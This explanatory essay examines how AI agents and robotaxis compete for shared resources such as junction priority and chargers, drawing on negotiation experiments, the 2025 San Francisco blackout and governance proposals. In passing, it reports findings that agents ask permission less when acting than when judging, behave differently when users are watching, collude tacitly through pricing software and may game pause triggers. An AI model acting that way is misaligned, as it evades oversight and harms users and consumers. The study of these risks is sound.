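Suppose a woman takes a robotaxi to a hospital appointment at 10:00. The clinic will see her until 10:15, but after that she has to wait six weeks for another appointment, which she would pay €60 to avoid. Her route crosses six busy junctions, and each auctions priority separately. Without priority she arrives at 10:18. Each junction where her car goes first saves a minute, so it needs to win three auctions.

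Information about a user's need can be lost at each of the four steps that turn it into a claim: what the user wants, what the agent learns, what the agent reports, and what the protocol lets it express.

The user may misjudge what she wants. People tend to think of speed in euros per minute, so if the app asks, she may offer €2 a minute even though only the deadline matters to her. The agent may also know too little about her needs. If it sees only "10:00" in her calendar and calculates that even six wins would get her there at 10:12, it concludes that the appointment is lost and stops bidding.

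An agent that knows how much its user values priority may still bid a different amount. The robotaxi company collects the same fare no matter when its passenger arrives, and it values a minute of the car's time at perhaps 50 cents. The car therefore bids 50 cents at each of three junctions, although the passenger would gain by paying anything up to €20 at each.

Finally, each junction accepts only a single sum, so the car cannot bid for "three junctions or none". If it bids €20 each time but wins only twice, she pays for two crossings, arrives at 10:16 and still misses the appointment. A queue with priority classes would let the car express even less, and a first-come, first-served queue would let it express nothing. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, argues that market design was once limited mainly by traders' rationality, then by speed, then by control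 over the order of transactions, and is now limited mainly by how much detail participants can report. Software could easily submit a price for every possible arrival time, but the junctions would have to be able to use those prices.

### The car works for its operator

A robotaxi usually acts for the company that operates it, not for its passenger. Their interests overlap, since a company whose cars are always late loses customers, but they can conflict on a particular trip. Suppose a car carrying a passenger meets an empty one from the same company, and one must wait. The empty car is on its way to a customer who will cancel a €70 airport ride if it is late. The passenger's fare is fixed, so the company gains by sending the empty car first.

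The company could instead sell priority to the passenger, but once it knows she would pay €60, it can charge her €50 for crossings that cost it €1. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design, deploy and monetise agents, while users weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. A passenger may accept the company's agent because it is convenient, without being able to tell how often it puts other interests ahead of hers.

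Alternatively, an agent on her phone could make the claim and pay for it, while the car only drives. This would separate her interest from the company's, but the junction would then have to handle claims from thousands of individual claimants, each with a reason to exaggerate.

### What an agent can learn in a few minutes

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent learns about its user from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and reports that the market in which agents traded the books fell short mostly because they lacked information about their users,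 not because they traded badly.

An agent may predict its user's choices slightly better from past choices than from written instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an agent. An agent that saw only the choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of the person's later choices, and one that saw only the instructions predicted 71 per cent. Two past choices were as informative as the instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the full record of choices, so the problem was mostly how people described their preferences.

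People were also poor judges of which method suited them. About a quarter did better with written instructions, but participants who had to pick one of the two agents chose the better one no more often than chance.

A passenger's past choices would be less useful to an agent for an urgent trip to the hospital than for a commute. Someone who has turned down paid priority on two hundred commutes looks like someone who never wants it, and a mistake does the most harm on the rare urgent trip.

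Helping to design an agent can make people trust it without making it accurate. In Fell's *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), 12 people in the United Kingdom helped design agents to represent them in household energy decisions. Most came to feel that their agents represented them well. But when people and agents separately answered the same questions, on subjects such as smart charging for electric cars, they agreed only some of the time. The agents' answers were also more decisive and more alike than the people's. The sample is tiny, but if agents are more alike than the households they represent, more of them may choose the same hour to charge, which matters when households share equipment.

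Fell's participants doubted whether they could trust agents from self-interested parties such as energy suppliers. At first they all wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. That is feasible for choosing a tariff, but a junction auction may last less than a second. The passenger would have to give permission in advance, for example to spend up to €20 per crossing, and the agent could ask her about anything unusual.

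Whether the agent would ask is uncertain. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Every model asked less often when carrying out the task itself than when only judging a proposed action. Rewording a question without changing its meaning also changed how often a model acted, by up to 52.5 percentage points. A company that tests its agent only with hypothetical questions may therefore overestimate how often the agent will check with passengers. Supervised trial runs may mislead too, since *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that a user's presence changes how agents negotiate.

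### Project Deal

The best-known test of unequal agents with real users and real property is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

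Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods in person. Participants did not know which market was real or that the models differed until they had completed a survey.

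| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |
| Perceived fairness, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 compared with 4.06 | Practically identical |

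The mean price was about $20, so the stronger model improved a typical price by 12 or 13 per cent. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The estimated price gains may be somewhat high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice that they were worse off. Participants saw their results from all four markets before they ranked them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) attributes this to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got, which is true of most real markets but not of this experiment. Perhaps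 participants cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars.

Even the stronger agents worked with thin information. One of them bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

The participants were volunteers from a single office who traded second-hand goods with colleagues, using money from their employer. In that setting, a failed deal does little harm and nobody is waiting behind the buyer. Claiming a charger or a junction is much simpler than selling a bicycle, so negotiating skill may matter less there. But an agent may make such claims dozens of times a day, so even a small disadvantage adds up, and a passenger who loses four seconds at a junction is less likely to notice than someone who sells a bike too cheaply.

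### Does the stronger model always win?

*Project Deal* compared two models from one company. Larger experiments with other companies' models have produced less clear-cut results. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was.

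Among models from the same company, the stronger one got a larger share of the gains. When a GPT-5.2 seller faced the weaker GPT-5-mini instead of another GPT-5.2, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Capability was a poor predictor of a model's share when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's best Gemini model kept 48 per cent.

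The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, and the most capable group never did. One of the easiest protections for someone with a weak agent would be a few lines of ordinary software that check each contract for a loss before the agent signs it.

The user's instructions may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively did not significantly affect sales or prices, and in *Project Swap* the model again mattered more than the instructions. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results varied more when agents negotiated from people's prompts than when people negotiated directly.

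In Liang and Xu's tests, the level of patience that the prompts gave each side accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design could explain. A company can set its agent's patience however it likes, regardless of how much delay really hurts the company. This puts the hospital passenger at a disadvantage, because a more patient opponent can wait until her agent gives in. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) adds that the other party may probe, pressure or flatter an agent, or invent urgency of its own, to get information or concessions that the user never authorised.

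### Rules that leave less to negotiate

Free bargaining gives a better negotiator the most opportunity to gain an advantage, and it is slow. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations but took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark.

Limiting agents to numerical offers removes flattery and pressure but does not make negotiation equal. When Liang and Xu imposed this limit, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, two of the three tiers of Gemini models shifted in favour of sellers, and the differences between companies remained.

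Agents have nothing to negotiate under a fixed rule such as first come, first served, so Haiku would get the same place in the queue as Opus if both arrived at the same moment. Agents then compete to arrive first. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of advantage: whether a person has an agent at all, how good it is, and how many the person can run. Speed is part of quality, and an owner with fifty agents can watch fifty chargers at once. A charger can reduce both advantages by collecting requests for a minute, counting one per user and drawing lots. Stock exchanges can similarly collect orders over a short interval and process them together, so that traders gain nothing by being a millisecond faster. Rules that let agents say less are harder for a clever agent to exploit, but they are also less able to respond to real needs, and a lottery would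 ignore a user's hospital appointment.

Payments that make truthful reports the best strategy avoid part of this trade-off, because an agent can express urgency but gains nothing by being cunning. The outcome then depends mainly on how well the agent knows its user. Suppose the junctions sold the three crossings as a package in a second-price auction, and the highest rival bid was €30. An agent that knew the appointment was worth €60 would win and leave its passenger €30 better off. An agent that guessed €10 would lose, a mistake it could have avoided by asking the passenger but not by bargaining better.

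Language models may be useful for asking such questions. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) tested programs that question bidders and then bid for them in simulated auctions for combinations of items. The best came close to the most efficient allocation with as few as a fifth of the queries an older method needed. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies the same idea to problems such as assigning students to courses, and reports better allocations with less mental effort for participants.

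If the operator of a junction or charger gave everyone the same bidding program, differences between agents would matter much less. Users would then have to trust the operator with the most they would pay, which is risky if the operator also collects the payments. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions the related ideas of a baseline service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. Such credentials would be hard to apply on a road, where a car cannot choose whom it meets at a junction.

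### Equal starting budgets

Agents can also differ in how much they have to spend. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or high-priority time slots. Carlino and colleagues suggested equal credits for drivers at junctions, but this proposal covers a much wider range of resources and is meant to remedy inequality between agents as well as inequality of wealth.

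They build on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources in an auction where everyone starts with equal purchasing power. On this view, the result is fair if it passes the *envy test*, meaning nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 10 credits. Ana buys a morning charging slot for 8 and keeps 2, and Ben buys an evening slot for 3 and keeps 7. The division passes if neither would swap their slot and remaining credits for the other's. Since both started with the same credits, they end up with different things because of their preferences.

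Tomašev and colleagues allow the test to apply either to the users or to their agents, and the two can give different results. If Ben's agent had no record that he had to be at a hospital in the morning, it would accept the evening slot, and the division would pass the test for agents even though it failed for Ben.

The main objection to equal budgets, which their proponents also raise, is that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys, so equal budgets need not lead to equal chances. The karma experiment supports this, since everyone started with the same credits but those who bid well gained much more than the rest. Equal budgets would therefore work better with an auction in which bidding honestly is the best strategy, though an agent would still have to decide which days to save its credits for.

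The proposal also assumes that everyone takes part through an agent, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that people who have no agent, or do not want one, would need something else. Fairness can reduce the total benefit, a loss economists call the *price of fairness*.

For robotaxis, someone would also have to decide who counts as a user. If each company received the same budget of credits, a company with ten cars could outbid one with a thousand for almost every passenger. A budget per car would reward large fleets. Giving the credits to passengers avoids both problems only if the company has to spend them on that passenger's trip.

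## Who protects people who have no agent in the contest?

Credits for passengers don't help people outside the robotaxis. Pedestrians, residents, human drivers and patients waiting for an ambulance can all lose time or safety when robotaxis settle who goes first, but none of them has an agent that could bid or object. An arrangement can therefore harm them even when it suits every agent that agreed to it.

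Suppose two robotaxi fleets keep empty cars near a railway station. The cars have nowhere to wait, so they circle the block, which costs each fleet €30 an hour. Their agents then agree that one fleet will wait along the left side of a nearby street and the other along the right. This saves each fleet €30 an hour but narrows the street to one lane. Four buses an hour use the street, each carrying 30 passengers, and each bus now takes four minutes longer. Together, the passengers lose eight hours every hour. If an hour of their time is worth €10, they lose €80, which is more than the €60 the two fleets save.

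Better bargaining would not help the passengers, because both agents have already served their principals well. VCG payments would not help them either, because these payments charge each bidder for the losses it causes the other bidders, and the passengers are not bidders.

Agents may not need to communicate to collude. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Margins rose by about 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors, although the programs had no direct channel between them. Companies usually gain from such collusion at consumers' expense, so they have little reason to look for it.

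### Emergency vehicles first

One safeguard is to define a class of users who always get priority. Legislators have long done this for emergency vehicles. Drivers must make way for lights and sirens, and police can fine those who don't. A driverless car can follow the rule only if its software recognises the emergency and the car has room to move aside.

The US road-safety agency told developers of driverless cars in a letter on 8 July that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, called this a "functional insufficiency" and denied that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". He said the agency would meet the developers by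 the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter mentions the agency's enforcement powers and the fines and jail terms that human drivers face, but it names no company and sets no specific penalty.

Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo as the clear target of NHTSA's demand that autonomous vehicle companies fix interference with first responders. In late May, a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites at least six cases up to March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo, including one during the response to a mass shooting. In June, an officer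 moved another Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion.

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had already logged about 50 written reports that year of interference by driverless cars, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). WIRED reported in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* that officials from San Francisco and Austin later told NHTSA that Waymo's cars were getting worse.

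In reply to the July letter, a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Live in the Future said that the company's cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California and respond appropriately in the overwhelming majority of cases. The spokesperson also said that Waymo had trained more than 35,000 first responders. The first figure helps put the known incidents in proportion, but it is not a failure rate. If 99.9 per cent of the encounters went well, 50 a week would still go badly in California alone.

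### Is it really an ambulance?

A car can detect an emergency vehicle's flashing lights, but a program that manages a junction may receive only a message. Some traffic lights already turn green for emergency vehicles that flash a coded infrared signal. Ordinary drivers could buy similar transmitters, and in 2005 the US Congress made it a crime to use them without authorisation.

A *digital signature* is harder to copy. It is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A city could use signatures as follows:

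1. The dispatch centre gives each ambulance its own secret key.
2. When it sends an ambulance to an emergency, it also issues a signed pass that names the vehicle and expires after, say, 20 minutes.
3. The ambulance sends the junction this pass with its current time and position, and signs the whole message with its own key.
4. The junction checks both signatures, the expiry time and whether the message is fresh.

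The ambulance's signature identifies the vehicle, and the dispatcher's signature shows that it is on a call. The pass has to expire quickly because, as Reid and colleagues explain, there may be no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Signatures do not prevent a dispatcher from marking too many trips as urgent, and the system fails if the network is down.

A car that cannot check a claim should usually yield anyway. If yielding costs 10 cents in delay and blocking a real ambulance does €1,000 of harm on average, yielding is the better choice whenever the chance that the claim is genuine exceeds 1 in 10,000. The city can later use its records to identify and fine false claimants.

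### Reserved shares, caps and charges

A *reserved share* sets aside part of a resource for people who might otherwise get none. The operator or a regulator sets its size, and the scheduler enforces it by refusing everyone else. Reserving bandwidth wastes little, because other traffic can use it until an ambulance needs it. But a charging bay reserved for private drivers has to stay empty until one arrives, since a robotaxi already charging there may not leave in time. A reserve can also be too small for an emergency.

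A *cap* limits how much a fleet may use. A city or state can write a cap into a company's permit and withdraw the permit if the company exceeds it. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the Uber and Lyft driver Hector Castellanos proposes limiting self-driving cars to 5 per cent of California's ride-hailing vehicles. That would protect drivers' jobs, but it would not stop hundreds of robotaxis from gathering in one district. Capping the number of robotaxis in each district would protect bystanders more directly. Similarly, limiting the number of bays that fleets use would protect drivers at San Diego's public chargers.

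The third option is to charge fleets for the harm they do to others. In the station example, the city could use the cars' location data to bill the fleets €80 an hour for narrowing the street. The fleets would abandon the deal, because it saves them only €60. But if the city put the harm at €50, the deal would still be profitable and the passengers would still be late. Charges are a poor way to protect ambulances, because a rich company may treat them as a running cost and payment can't undo a patient's delay.

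### When every car needs a person at once

A person who can intervene is supposed to handle cases the rules don't cover. The company usually decides how many such people to employ, though a regulator can set a minimum. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested this safeguard.

The outage affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

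Waymo (2026) and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), both filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, describe what happened that day. SFMTA wrote its comments with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation where the outage began and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
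| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for remote help rise far above the usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 17:32 | The city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area around a fire near Grant Avenue |
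| 17:43 | Dispatchers call the hotline because a Waymo is blocking Grant Avenue |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call about the ambulance again |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about three and eight o'clock, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between two o'clock and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage itself. Emergency calls rose by about 40 per cent that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars.

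Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The company cautions that many of them may have had other causes, such as congestion. Remote help therefore worked in most cases, but it could take too long. The published totals do not include the length of each stop.

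A company can normally manage with few helpers because its cars get stuck at different times. Suppose each of 829 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight need help at once, and the number rarely exceeds 17, so 20 helpers are enough. If a blackout raises the share to 10 per cent, about 83 cars need help at once and most of them have to wait. Language-model agents overload a resource in the same way when their choices are correlated, but here the scarce resource is people's attention.

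The ambulance crew had to compete for that attention too. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge had also delayed answers on the first-responder hotline. A reserved share would have helped. The dispatchers' 31 calls amount to about six an hour. If calls came at random and took five minutes each, two workers who handled nothing else could have answered about nine in ten immediately, although answering a call does not by itself move a stuck car.

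Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests for help. Both changes should help in the next blackout. The second also moves some decisions from people back to rules. A car that goes ahead without confirmation clears the junction sooner but has a higher risk of crashing.

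When remote help was too slow, first responders had to move the cars themselves. Waymo knew of two such cases, while the city's records show at least four. At the March hearing, the company and the city agreed that they were relying too much on first responders to do this.

### Logs and appeals

The city could not investigate the stops properly because it had no access to their locations or durations. Public logs would let people outside a company check what its cars did. California's regulator already requires companies to report such stops, but Waymo claims the details are confidential. It first said the same of the December totals, then released them voluntarily. SFMTA wants the number, length and location of stops to be public, partly so that planners can find patterns, such as company depots too close to critical city services. Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop can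 show whether the car needed help. The city could publish the data with that caveat and leave out passengers' names and destinations.

A log is also of little use if the company can alter it. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign its own agents' records and that participants share a log in which any later change is detectable. A signature commits the company to its account but does not prove the account is true, so independent records help, such as the city's list of cars its crews moved.

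Logs are most useful if someone can act on them. A resident whose street fills with waiting robotaxis needs an appeal body with the power to change the rule. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations sharing a system should specify arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance. But a contract normally gives rights only to those who sign it, so a city would have to open the arbitration to residents, for example as a condition of the companies' permits. Even then, an appeal would be too slow to help a patient whose ambulance is stuck.

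### Can rules written beforehand represent people?

One argument for letting machines settle these contests alone is that the people they affect have already had their say:

1. The people at risk, or officials acting for them, help write the rules.
2. The rules cover the situations that arise.
3. The machines follow the rules.
4. If a rule works badly, people can find out and change it before it does serious harm.
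5. Therefore, the rules represent these people adequately, even though none of them is present when the machines decide.

San Francisco's experience casts doubt on several of these premises. SFMTA has found that companies cooperate best with local agencies while waiting for a permit decision, so the city's influence on the rules may weaken once the permit is granted. NHTSA's letter shows that cars do not always make way for emergency crews. People also failed to fix a known problem in time. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after a text message from the mayor.

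The deeper objection is that nobody can write rules for situations they have not foreseen. Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". Its rule for dark traffic lights had worked in smaller outages, but the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and did not suit the larger fleet. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

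One reply, suggested by SFMTA's filing, is that regulators can require plans for blackouts and earthquakes without predicting the details, because everyone knows these events will happen, whatever companies call them. Regulators can also set a default for situations that no other rule fits. For instance, a car could leave the traffic lane, stop taking passengers and let first responders move it.

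But these defaults also depend on assumptions that may not hold. After an earthquake, the side of the road may be part of an evacuation route, the phone network may be down, and the depots may have no power. The argument therefore works best for frequent contests with small losses, such as queues for a charger, where people can notice a bad rule and change it. Where a single failure can kill someone, regulators also need to test the rules with realistic numbers of cars, and someone needs the authority to stop a fleet.

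### When the agents belong to different organisations

The law mostly deals with each company separately. A California law, AB 1777, which largely took effect in July 2026, lets police send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars. Such an order would not by itself have cleared Grant Avenue, because a stuck car cannot drive away.

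Federal performance standards for driverless cars and new safety guidance are still in development, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. San Francisco has asked the state to require consultation with local agencies, data on stops, joint exercises, and emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that called for new rules in that proceeding.

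Competition law in the United States and the European Union bars rivals from agreeing to fix prices, but generally lets a company follow a competitor's public prices. The two fleets at the station did not fix a price, so the bus passengers would have to rely on parking and traffic rules.

Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report concerns language-model agents, though parts of it may apply to robotaxis. It creates no legal duties and makes no policy recommendations. It distinguishes systems that one organisation runs, systems that several organisations share under an agreement, and open environments where nobody is in charge. For shared systems, it advises organisations to agree on usage limits, test their agents together and report incidents to one another. The shared infrastructure should enforce quotas or prices, and slow or pause the agents when total use gets too high. Voluntary restraint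 is not enough, just as it is not enough on the Internet, where some senders slow down and others do not.

The report also advises keeping the exact trigger for such a pause secret so that agents cannot game it. Residents then cannot check whether the limit protects them unless an independent auditor can see the trigger.

These measures do not necessarily protect outsiders, because the participants may write the agreement themselves. The two fleets at the station could limit their use, sign accurate logs and settle every dispute between them, and the buses could still run late. A city can prevent this by setting its own terms for access to its streets.

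Reid and colleagues also point out that some harms come from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. If 100 cars from five companies each delay an ambulance by one second, the patient waits 100 seconds longer, but it would be hard to hold any one company responsible. A city could limit the number of cars on the ambulance's route and divide that number among the companies, so that it would not have to prove who caused the delay.
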